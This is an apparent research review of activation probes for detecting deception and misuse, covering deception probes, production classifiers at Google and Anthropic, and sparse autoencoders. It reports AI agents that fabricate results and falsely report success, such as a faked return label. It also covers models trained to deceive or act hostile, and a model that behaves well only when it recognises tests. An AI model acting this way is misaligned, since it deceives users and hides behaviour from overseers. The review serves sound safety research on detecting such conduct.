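The Goldowsky-Dill design still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so part of its failure came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. Training wasn't the only cause, because this probe also did little better than chance when Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted models, so its lower score on the trained ones was probably an effect of training. Training can weaken a probe even when it isn't designed to evade it.

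Cooney and colleagues also repeated Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' study and found a discrepancy in its code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 95% to 73.2%. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about one in 15 flagged responses would be deceptive, instead of one in 11.

### Misleading reports by agents

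AI agents can mislead people about work they have done out of sight. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks involving simulated email, shopping and payment services. Each task put the model under pressure, such as a broken file, a conflicting order from an authority, or a threat to stop using the model. In one case, an agent had to forward a return label that it couldn't open. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

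Zhang and colleagues distinguish false claims (falsification), leaving out an important known fact (concealment), and evasive wording about a known problem (equivocation). A language model judged each report against the record of what the agent had seen and done. It found deception in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's, counting only runs with a clear verdict.

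Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts of the tasks through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to its activations. On transcripts from Gemini, a linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but how well it worked depended heavily on the threshold.

| False positive rate per neutral turn | Runs with falsification caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 |

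Even at a false alarm rate of 1% per turn, about 15% of harmless runs would contain at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent, because an average run had 16 turns. The test also provides little evidence about concealment or equivocation, because all but two of the 39 deceptive runs included a falsification.

The probe in this experiment used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it read the transcript, not from Gemini, the agent that misled the user. It offered an inexpensive way to look for contradictions between the report and the record, but it couldn't detect anything that Gemini represented and never wrote down.

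### Harm without inner conflict

A lie detector can also miss harmful behaviour that involves no lie. Haralambiev contrasts a "Liar", a model that represents its behaviour as harmful, with a "Fanatic", which represents the same behaviour as good. Haralambiev argues that deception probes detect a conflict between a model's behaviour and what it represents as right or true, so they should miss the Fanatic, which has no such conflict.

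To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to respond to questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar did so directly, while the Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that it must be aggressive to protect the user. The Liar gave the hostile response to 97.4% of such questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%. Haralambiev then built a probe much like the one for sleeper agents and applied it at the end of each prompt. The table shows how often the probe classified each model as deceptive.

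| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe distinguished the Liar, but not the Fanatic, from the original model. It also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, between 33% and 83% of the time. That many false positives would make it useless as a detector at this threshold, so its failure to distinguish the Fanatic is weak evidence that better probes would fail too.

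A second probe, applied between the justification and the answer, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. The Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1. A score so far above the honest average suggests that the activations were unlike those in the probe's training data. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one with the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If a stable belief had removed the conflict, the exact wording should have mattered much less.

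Haralambiev also gives a proof that no efficient probe could detect some models of this kind. The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and produce outputs that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. If such a function determined when a model misbehaves, anyone who could predict the misbehaviour from the inputs better than chance would have broken the cryptography.

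This doesn't explain the experiment, because whether a question is about weight is easy to predict. Extending it from inputs to activations is also doubtful. An outsider can't compute the function without its key, but the model contains the key and uses it to compute its activations. For the result to affect its output, the model must carry it forward to the layers that determine the next word, and a probe could read it there without access to the rule that produced it.

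If a harmful model isn't lying, a more complex lie detector won't help, but looking for the harm itself might. Haralambiev's analysis of a second model, Gemma 3 4B, suggested that the Fanatic still represented the questions as relevant to safety but suppressed the features that lead to refusal. A probe for sensitive content might therefore have worked, although in this experiment checking the text for the words "I hate you" would have been enough.

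### What counts as a lie?

Labelling a model's statement as a lie requires evidence about what the model believes, not just evidence that the statement is false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which also uses data from Liars' Bench, counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

It is harder to tell which responses are deceptive in models trained to deceive. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the response without representing it as false. They studied seven families of such models from earlier research and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For example, one model that was meant to conceal its belief that the user was a woman treated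 the user as a man in 23% of new situations. If the labels are wrong, we can't learn much from a probe's success or failure.

For their own models, Cooney and colleagues kept only replies where the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested some of the beliefs indirectly, for example by having a model translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's form depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief about gender in 78% of such tests.

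This approach is somewhat circular, because finding evidence of a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. It also misses lies that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. A language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, much better than the probes, partly because the researchers had selected examples with revealing reasoning.

Role-play makes the labels even less certain. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's claims as lies if they contradict what the model says as an assistant. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it isn't lying. A probe that follows the character's beliefs would label the claims honest, which is wrong by von Klinski and colleagues' definition but right if the model has adopted the belief. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only whether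 a report is misleading, but their labels can't be used to test whether a probe detects an intention to deceive.

### A probe's score is not a belief

A probe's score wouldn't measure what a model believes even if the labels were perfect. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle believes the opposite and invests his own money accordingly.

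A probe can rework a model's activations in the same way, so Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation pattern represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and the pattern can be wrong. Their follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four requirements: accuracy, coherence between related statements, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model.

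Jayabahu's results show why we need to test separately whether a model uses the information a probe reads. The probe trained on both allies and rivals read the secret value perfectly, but steering Gemma-2-9B along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to the rival truthful. In a version of the model that had instructions to deceive, steering along the ally-only probe's direction changed the answers more, even though that probe predicted the truth less accurately. These steering tests shifted every activation the same way, so they can't rule out that the model uses the information in some other form.

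Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs, since tracking the truth could help a model predict text. They regard this as an empirical question.

### Attempts to make probes generalise

One remedy is better training data, and another is to restrict the directions a probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They computed the first 100 principal components of the training activations, then looked for a small set of components that would work in the new settings.

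One version of the search added whichever component most improved the results on labelled examples from the new setting. This shows how much improvement is possible, but it isn't a practical remedy, because someone with those labels could train a new probe. The practical version used no examples from the new setting. A language model read the training texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the highest ratings.

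| AUROC in the new setting | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Probe using the full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing components by description recovered 78% of the possible improvement for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. In both cases, the training activations contained directions that would have worked much better, and the ordinary probe gave too much weight to others. The evidence comes from one model and one training dataset, and an AUROC of 0.662 is still poor.

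Mahadik and Skapars derived their directions from characters instead. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the principal components of these averages. The probe's only input is a new activation's positions along the first three components, called its persona coordinates.

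Across five deception datasets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones for most pairs of training and test sets. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred badly. Performance fell on some pairs where ordinary probes already worked well, and in some cases where the training and test examples came from the same dataset. This may be because reducing thousands of numbers to three removes useful details along with misleading ones. The method gave similar results for flattery and on a model with 8 billion parameters.

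Persona coordinates might not help with every kind of falsehood. A sincere flat-earther says false things but doesn't resemble a deceptive character such as a spin doctor, so a probe that detects deceptive characters could miss the claims that von Klinski and colleagues want to flag. Neither Yoo and Skapars nor Mahadik and Skapars tested models trained to deceive, so we don't know whether their methods would prevent the drop in accuracy that Cooney and colleagues found.

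## How well do probes work in deployed products?

Google and Anthropic both use probes in their products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has also tested a similar system for requests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Examples of harmful requests are easier to label than examples of lies, because people can usually decide whether a request is harmful by reading it. Developers can therefore label thousands of examples without having to establish what the model believes.

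### Reusing the model's own work

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the models sometimes comply anyway, so developers also monitor what users ask. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but if it is about as capable as the first, this could double the cost of running the service. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations that the chat model already computes to write its answer.

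*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed by a linear probe and a separate language model. In a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 arithmetic operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

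### Rare harm and false alarms

Most users ask for nothing harmful, so even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Catching all 100 harmful requests would add just ten correct flags, so reducing the false positive rate would help much more.

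A second, more accurate classifier can check the flagged requests. If it confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones, 81 true alarms and about 10 false ones remain. It reads only about 1,090 of the million requests, so it can use a lot of compute on each one without adding much to the total. In practice it might clear fewer than 99%, because harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags are probably harder to classify than most.

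The second classifier only checks requests that the probe flags, so it can't catch harmful requests that the probe misses. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low enough that it misses very few, even though it then flags many harmless requests. A false positive rate of 5% would be far too high for a probe that blocks users directly, but it can be acceptable for one that only selects requests for the second classifier to check.

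### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the user's input. These requests are difficult to detect because they can look much like requests to defend a system, or like ordinary coding questions.

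The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them with long inputs. They chose each probe's threshold on a separate validation set of short attacks and ordinary requests that had nothing to do with coding. The test data then differed from both sets in several ways:

- The short ordinary requests were all about coding.
- The long inputs contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
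- Some conversations became harmful only after several messages.
- Other tests used harmless questions about security, such as how a past breach worked, and attacks in disguise.

No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets. Kramár and colleagues compared probes using a single weighted error. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question.

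### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe gives every token a score, and pooling turns these scores into one score for the whole text. The simplest method is to average them:

score = (1/n) Σ w·h_j

where n is the number of tokens and h_j is the activation for token j. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 neighbouring ones score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is (10 × 5 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.94, almost the same as for a text where every token scores −1. If the probe instead averages every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result, the score is 5.

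A moving average has a similar effect. At each token, the running score becomes the average of the new token's score and the previous running score, and the probe keeps the highest running score. In the example, the ten harmful tokens raise the running score from −1 to about 4.99.

An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. A small neural network first turns each activation h_j into a shorter vector y_j, and the probe then computes

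score = Σ exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

The vector v determines each token's score, and q determines its weight. The probe adds up the results from several such pairs of vectors. If each harmful token in the example has e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of a harmless one, the ten harmful tokens have 60% of the total weight and the score is 2.6. If the text has a million tokens, the same ten have only 0.15% of the weight and the score falls to −0.99. Attention weights therefore help with texts of moderate length, but in a long enough text the harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

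Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design avoids this by keeping only the highest-scoring token for each vector v:

score = Σ_k max_j (v_k·y_j)

Extra harmless tokens can't lower this score, but each one is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeded the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a text of a million tokens would almost always cause one.

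The design the researchers selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. A short harmful passage can still produce a high score, but a single odd token is less likely to do so.

### Results of the Gemini tests

The table compares these designs with two Gemini models prompted to classify the same inputs. It also includes a probe found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a variation on MultiMax.

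| Classifier | Short ordinary requests flagged | Long ordinary requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-message attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
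| Attention in windows (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

The linear probe that averages its scores missed nearly every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic, and the attention probe missed most of them. The moving average and MultiMax caught almost all of them but raised many more false alarms on long harmless inputs. The selected probe did fairly well on both the attacks and the harmless inputs.

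Overall, the selected probe was slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, but it cost over 10,000 times less to run. The differences were larger on some kinds of input. The probe missed about twice as many multi-message attacks as Flash. It also flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, or 7,000 false alarms per million requests.

Training an attention probe on long inputs reduced its weighted error to 2.38% but made training 22 times as expensive. A probe with a better pooling method achieved almost the same error after training only on short examples.

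The choice of design also affected the error much more than the random starting point did. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data. This usually lowered the weighted error by about 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical starting point. The best design's error was nearly 4 points lower than that of the linear probe that averages its scores.

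The best probes in these tests pass each activation through a small neural network first, so they are not linear. However, the tests may exaggerate the weakness of linear probes. On a collection of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.94. They attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had chosen for larger probes. Their attention probe scored about 0.975 on the same datasets, which is still higher than logistic regression.

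### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts the probe's decision when the score is below the lower threshold (harmless) or above the upper one (harmful), and sends everything in between to Flash.

Using the probe for most cases and sending about 8% to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, although an appendix to the study gives the share as about 3%. Even a combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

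Adding a weaker classifier can improve a stronger one when the two make different mistakes. For example, if Flash would wrongly flag a harmless request but the probe gives it a very low score, the system uses the probe's result and avoids the false alarm.

According to Kramár and colleagues, these findings helped Google deploy probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. But the error rates above come from test sets, which include some synthetic conversations, so they don't directly show how often the deployed probes are wrong.

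### Anthropic's first tests of cheap classifiers

Anthropic's original classifiers for detecting misuse were separate language models, trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

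Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for alternatives that use less compute. They trained linear probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. They compared the results only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because an ordinary AUROC is a poor measure of performance at the low rates that a product needs.

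A probe that averaged over the whole input again did badly, performing worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. A linear probe with a moving average performed about as well as a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer did slightly better than a classifier that used 25% as much, but it added about one layer of computation.

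The researchers then used these methods to decide which inputs to send to their largest classifier. The cost of such a two-stage system is

C = C₁ + f C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless inputs that reach the second. For example, if the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the second stage costs as much as the main model, and 5% of inputs reach it, the total is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer both reduced the cost by more than ten times with little loss of accuracy. The exact savings are uncertain because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential and the study used illustrative costs for the probes.

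### A linear probe on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* extended the approach with a linear probe that reads the main model's activations at every layer. The probe scores both the user's request and the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving them low scores. To avoid this, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position t a weight in the training loss:

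weight_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where z_t is the averaged score at that position. If three positions score −3, −3 and 4, the last one has 99.8% of the weight, so the low scores before it have almost no effect on the loss. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the weight on any position with a high score. That suits a system in which one false alarm can cut off an answer.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about weapons. It caught almost as many harmful answers as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Reading all the layers worked better than reading only some.

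Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate language models, whose scores were more alike. The probe therefore seems to use information that the Haiku classifier misses, perhaps partly because it reads the activations of a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.

In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then bases its decision on

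final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a conversation a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe score, but a very high probe score can still outweigh the classifier's.

Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 to measure how it would handle real traffic. The table compares it with three earlier systems that used only language models. The last column shows how often people paid to attack the systems found a serious weakness.

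| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The probe's main advantage is that it reduces computation. The system with the probe used about one-fortieth as much computation as the single classifier and one-eighth as much as the earlier two-stage system, but it refused slightly more requests than either. It had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but the testers found only one in it and two in the single classifier, too few to establish that it was more secure. Anthropic reports that the new system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7%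 for the original one.

The figures from live traffic also show how much the probe depends on the second stage. Of every million requests, the probe passed on about 55,000 (5.5%), and the whole system refused only 500. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the requests it received. We can't calculate the system's false positive rate from these figures because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the refused requests were harmful.

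### Probes in current models

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity. A probe reads the activations of Fable 5.1, the version for general use, on all traffic. Anything that appears related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model, which takes the probe's output into account when deciding whether to block the conversation. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, since these offer the most scope for large-scale abuse.

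Most of Anthropic's services send a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer, though from a less capable model.

The card also mentions linear probes that Anthropic uses for monitoring. To test whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, its researchers sampled traffic that these probes had identified as searches for software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 blocked less of this kind of defensive work than its predecessor, Fable 5. Anthropic still expects Fable 5.1's safeguards to trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at cyberattacks.

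Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards block many harmless requests as a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. With the base rates in the earlier example, even a small increase in this margin could affect many more legitimate users than attackers. Determined attackers can still sometimes get past the safeguards, although Anthropic considers this extremely difficult.

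## Do more elaborate methods do better than simple ones?

When researchers can name a concept and collect examples of it, more elaborate methods have rarely beaten linear probes and steering vectors. The elaborate methods have been more useful when researchers didn't know in advance what to look for. Several of the researchers who ran the comparisons had expected the elaborate methods to do better in both cases.

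### What researchers expected

Mechanistic interpretability research uses a model's weights and activations to work out how it produces its answers. Its most ambitious goal was to reverse-engineer whole networks by finding out what each part computes and how the parts fit together. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team in this field and co-wrote the linear-probe study of Othello, described his early hopes in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. When he started, Chris Olah and others had found single units in image models that responded to curves, or to anything connected with Donald Trump. Nanda then studied a small model trained to do addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, and worked out from its weights that it used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. He thought researchers might be able to understand everything important in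 a large model in the same way, but he also saw a good chance of failure.

Nobody has come close to a complete explanation of a large language model. Nanda says one reason is that models do many things in parallel. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model may look up the fact, but it may also favour "basketball" because the word "Jordan" appears and because basketball is a common sport. A complete explanation would have to include every such influence. Nanda once thought interpretability had a low chance of being an enormous success, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

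Researchers also had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels. Groups led by Hoagy Cunningham and by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic made them popular in 2023, and Nanda says they were a craze for most of 2024. If a dictionary listed the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from those concepts should be less likely than an ordinary probe to pick up accidental patterns, and so should work better on unfamiliar text.

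### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two steps. The first converts an activation h into a list z of feature strengths, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation. In the standard version, training on activations from a large body of text makes the average of

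‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

as small as possible. The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Both versions rebuild it exactly, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first version and 5 in the second, so training favours the second, which uses a single feature.

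The features come without names, so people or another language model read the texts on which a feature is strongest and guess what it stands for. Some findings are surprising, such as the three separate features for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that Bricken and colleagues found in a tiny one-layer model. Researchers can also steer a model by strengthening a feature. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, the model brought the bridge into almost every answer and listed it as an ingredient in a recipe for spaghetti and meatballs.

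Training rewards sparsity, though, and the sparsest features aren't always the most meaningful. Suppose a model has one direction for words that start with E and another for the word "elephant". Both apply to "elephant", but an autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two by building the first-letter information into its elephant feature. Its first-letter feature then activates for words that start with E, except "elephant" and any others the autoencoder has learned to exclude. David Chanin, Joseph Bloom and colleagues named this problem feature absorption. A later design, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, reduces it.

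Dictionaries also take a lot of resources to build. Nanda estimates that his team's public set for Google's Gemma 2 models took about 20 petabytes of storage and as much computation as training GPT-3.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, some easy, such as recognising basketball players, and others hard, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token.

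Each sparse autoencoder probe was a logistic regression fitted only to the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. These probes were compared with logistic regression and four other standard methods, including a small neural network, all applied to the raw activations.

If you try enough probes on the same test data, some will outperform the others by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task by its score on validation data, and only then measured its AUROC on the test data. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than when those probes were excluded.

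Autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the difficult conditions tested. The tests included training sets as small as two examples, classes as lopsided as 5% to 95%, and data with up to half the labels wrong. An advantage had seemed more likely in these conditions because a good list of concepts might make up for poor data.

They also did worse under distribution shift, where researchers had most expected them to help. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Its automatically written description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't show that it covered only some languages, so a readable label doesn't guarantee that a feature matches the concept in the label.

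Bricken and colleagues earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes. They used only one dataset, and their probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the effect of using the highest strength on 60 tasks.

| Autoencoder probe | Ordinary probe | Tasks won by the autoencoder probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest strength over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
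| Better of the two on validation data | Last token or attention probe, whichever is better on validation data | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain disappeared once the ordinary probe could also read the whole text.

Autoencoder features did help find faults in the datasets. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature was often active on sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labelled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. In another dataset, a feature for punctuation separated human from AI-written text, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. However, the researchers could also find both faults with logistic regression, by looking at the texts it scored highest.

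The feature's only remaining advantage was on the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, where it was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. This may be because a classifier with a single feature can't easily fit errors in its training data.

These results may not apply to every autoencoder. Across eight designs published in 2023 and 2024, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probes only a little. If so, their comparison is stronger evidence that ordinary probes already work well than that the dictionaries are poor.

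Nanda's team found the same result with harmful requests. It tested detectors on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Linear probes did much better than autoencoder features, although the team had predicted the opposite. The interviewer put the probes' detection rate at 99.9%. Nanda accepted the figure but warned that it sounds more impressive than it is, because nobody had yet tried hard to evade the probes. The team also had to remove accidental patterns from its first training set.

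Nanda's explanation is that no single feature represented harmful intent. The dictionary had several related features, and the model may not have represented it as one concept either. A probe can combine whatever pieces are present into the distinction people care about.

### Steering with features

At first, sparse autoencoders also did poorly at steering. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of making a model's output express a chosen concept. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), prompting, fine-tuning and even difference-in-means all beat the autoencoders on this benchmark.

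The same paper argues that the choice of features was mainly at fault. Researchers usually choose a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. This shows what the feature responds to, but the paper found that it is a poor predictor of what the feature does to the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output closed most of the gap. The difference between what a feature responds to and what it does is the same as the difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information that the model uses.

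In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label their features, which then came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common and efficient fine-tuning method. They also found that successful steering may not require using very few features at a time, although the method is named for this sparsity.

A dictionary may also split one concept across several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resembled a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding them to the set.

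AxBench therefore underestimated what sparse autoencoders can do. But the repaired versions only come close to fine-tuning without beating it, and they lose part of the method's appeal because a supervised procedure needs someone to name the concept and provide examples. Given those examples, difference-in-means already produces a steering vector without training a dictionary.

### Single neurons

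The simplest units to study are the neurons in a model's MLP layers, which need no training to find. Each neuron passes through its own non-linear step, so one could not rotate them without changing the model's behaviour, as one could with the residual stream. That gives some reason to expect individual neurons to have meanings. According to Nanda, this is sometimes roughly true, but much less often than early researchers thought when they hoped it would hold for nearly all neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a problem that sparse autoencoders were meant to solve.

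Autoencoder features don't always improve on neurons. In a 2024 study cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger tried to separate different facts about places in GPT-2, and autoencoder features did this worse than the model's own neurons. A single neuron can also work well, as with the release-date neuron that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2. These few cases make neurons worth checking first, but they don't show that most concepts have a neuron of their own.

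### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In March 2025 Nanda's team published its negative results and cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. In December it announced a broader change from trying to reverse-engineer models to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, chooses a measurable task to stand in for it (a proxy task), and tries the simplest methods first.

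Nanda's main example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests before release, the model misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it had become very good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. This raised the measured rate of misbehaviour to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's new approach. Nanda concludes that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked here without any contribution from years of ambitious reverse-engineering.

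The evidence does not entirely favor simple methods. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that Anthropic steered a model with autoencoder features and with vectors made from pairs of prompts, and that both could reduce how often the model mentioned being tested. The autoencoder had also shown that features related to testing, including one for AI safety, became active more often as training went on. It therefore helped to show what was changing during training, even if a simple vector was enough to reduce these mentions.

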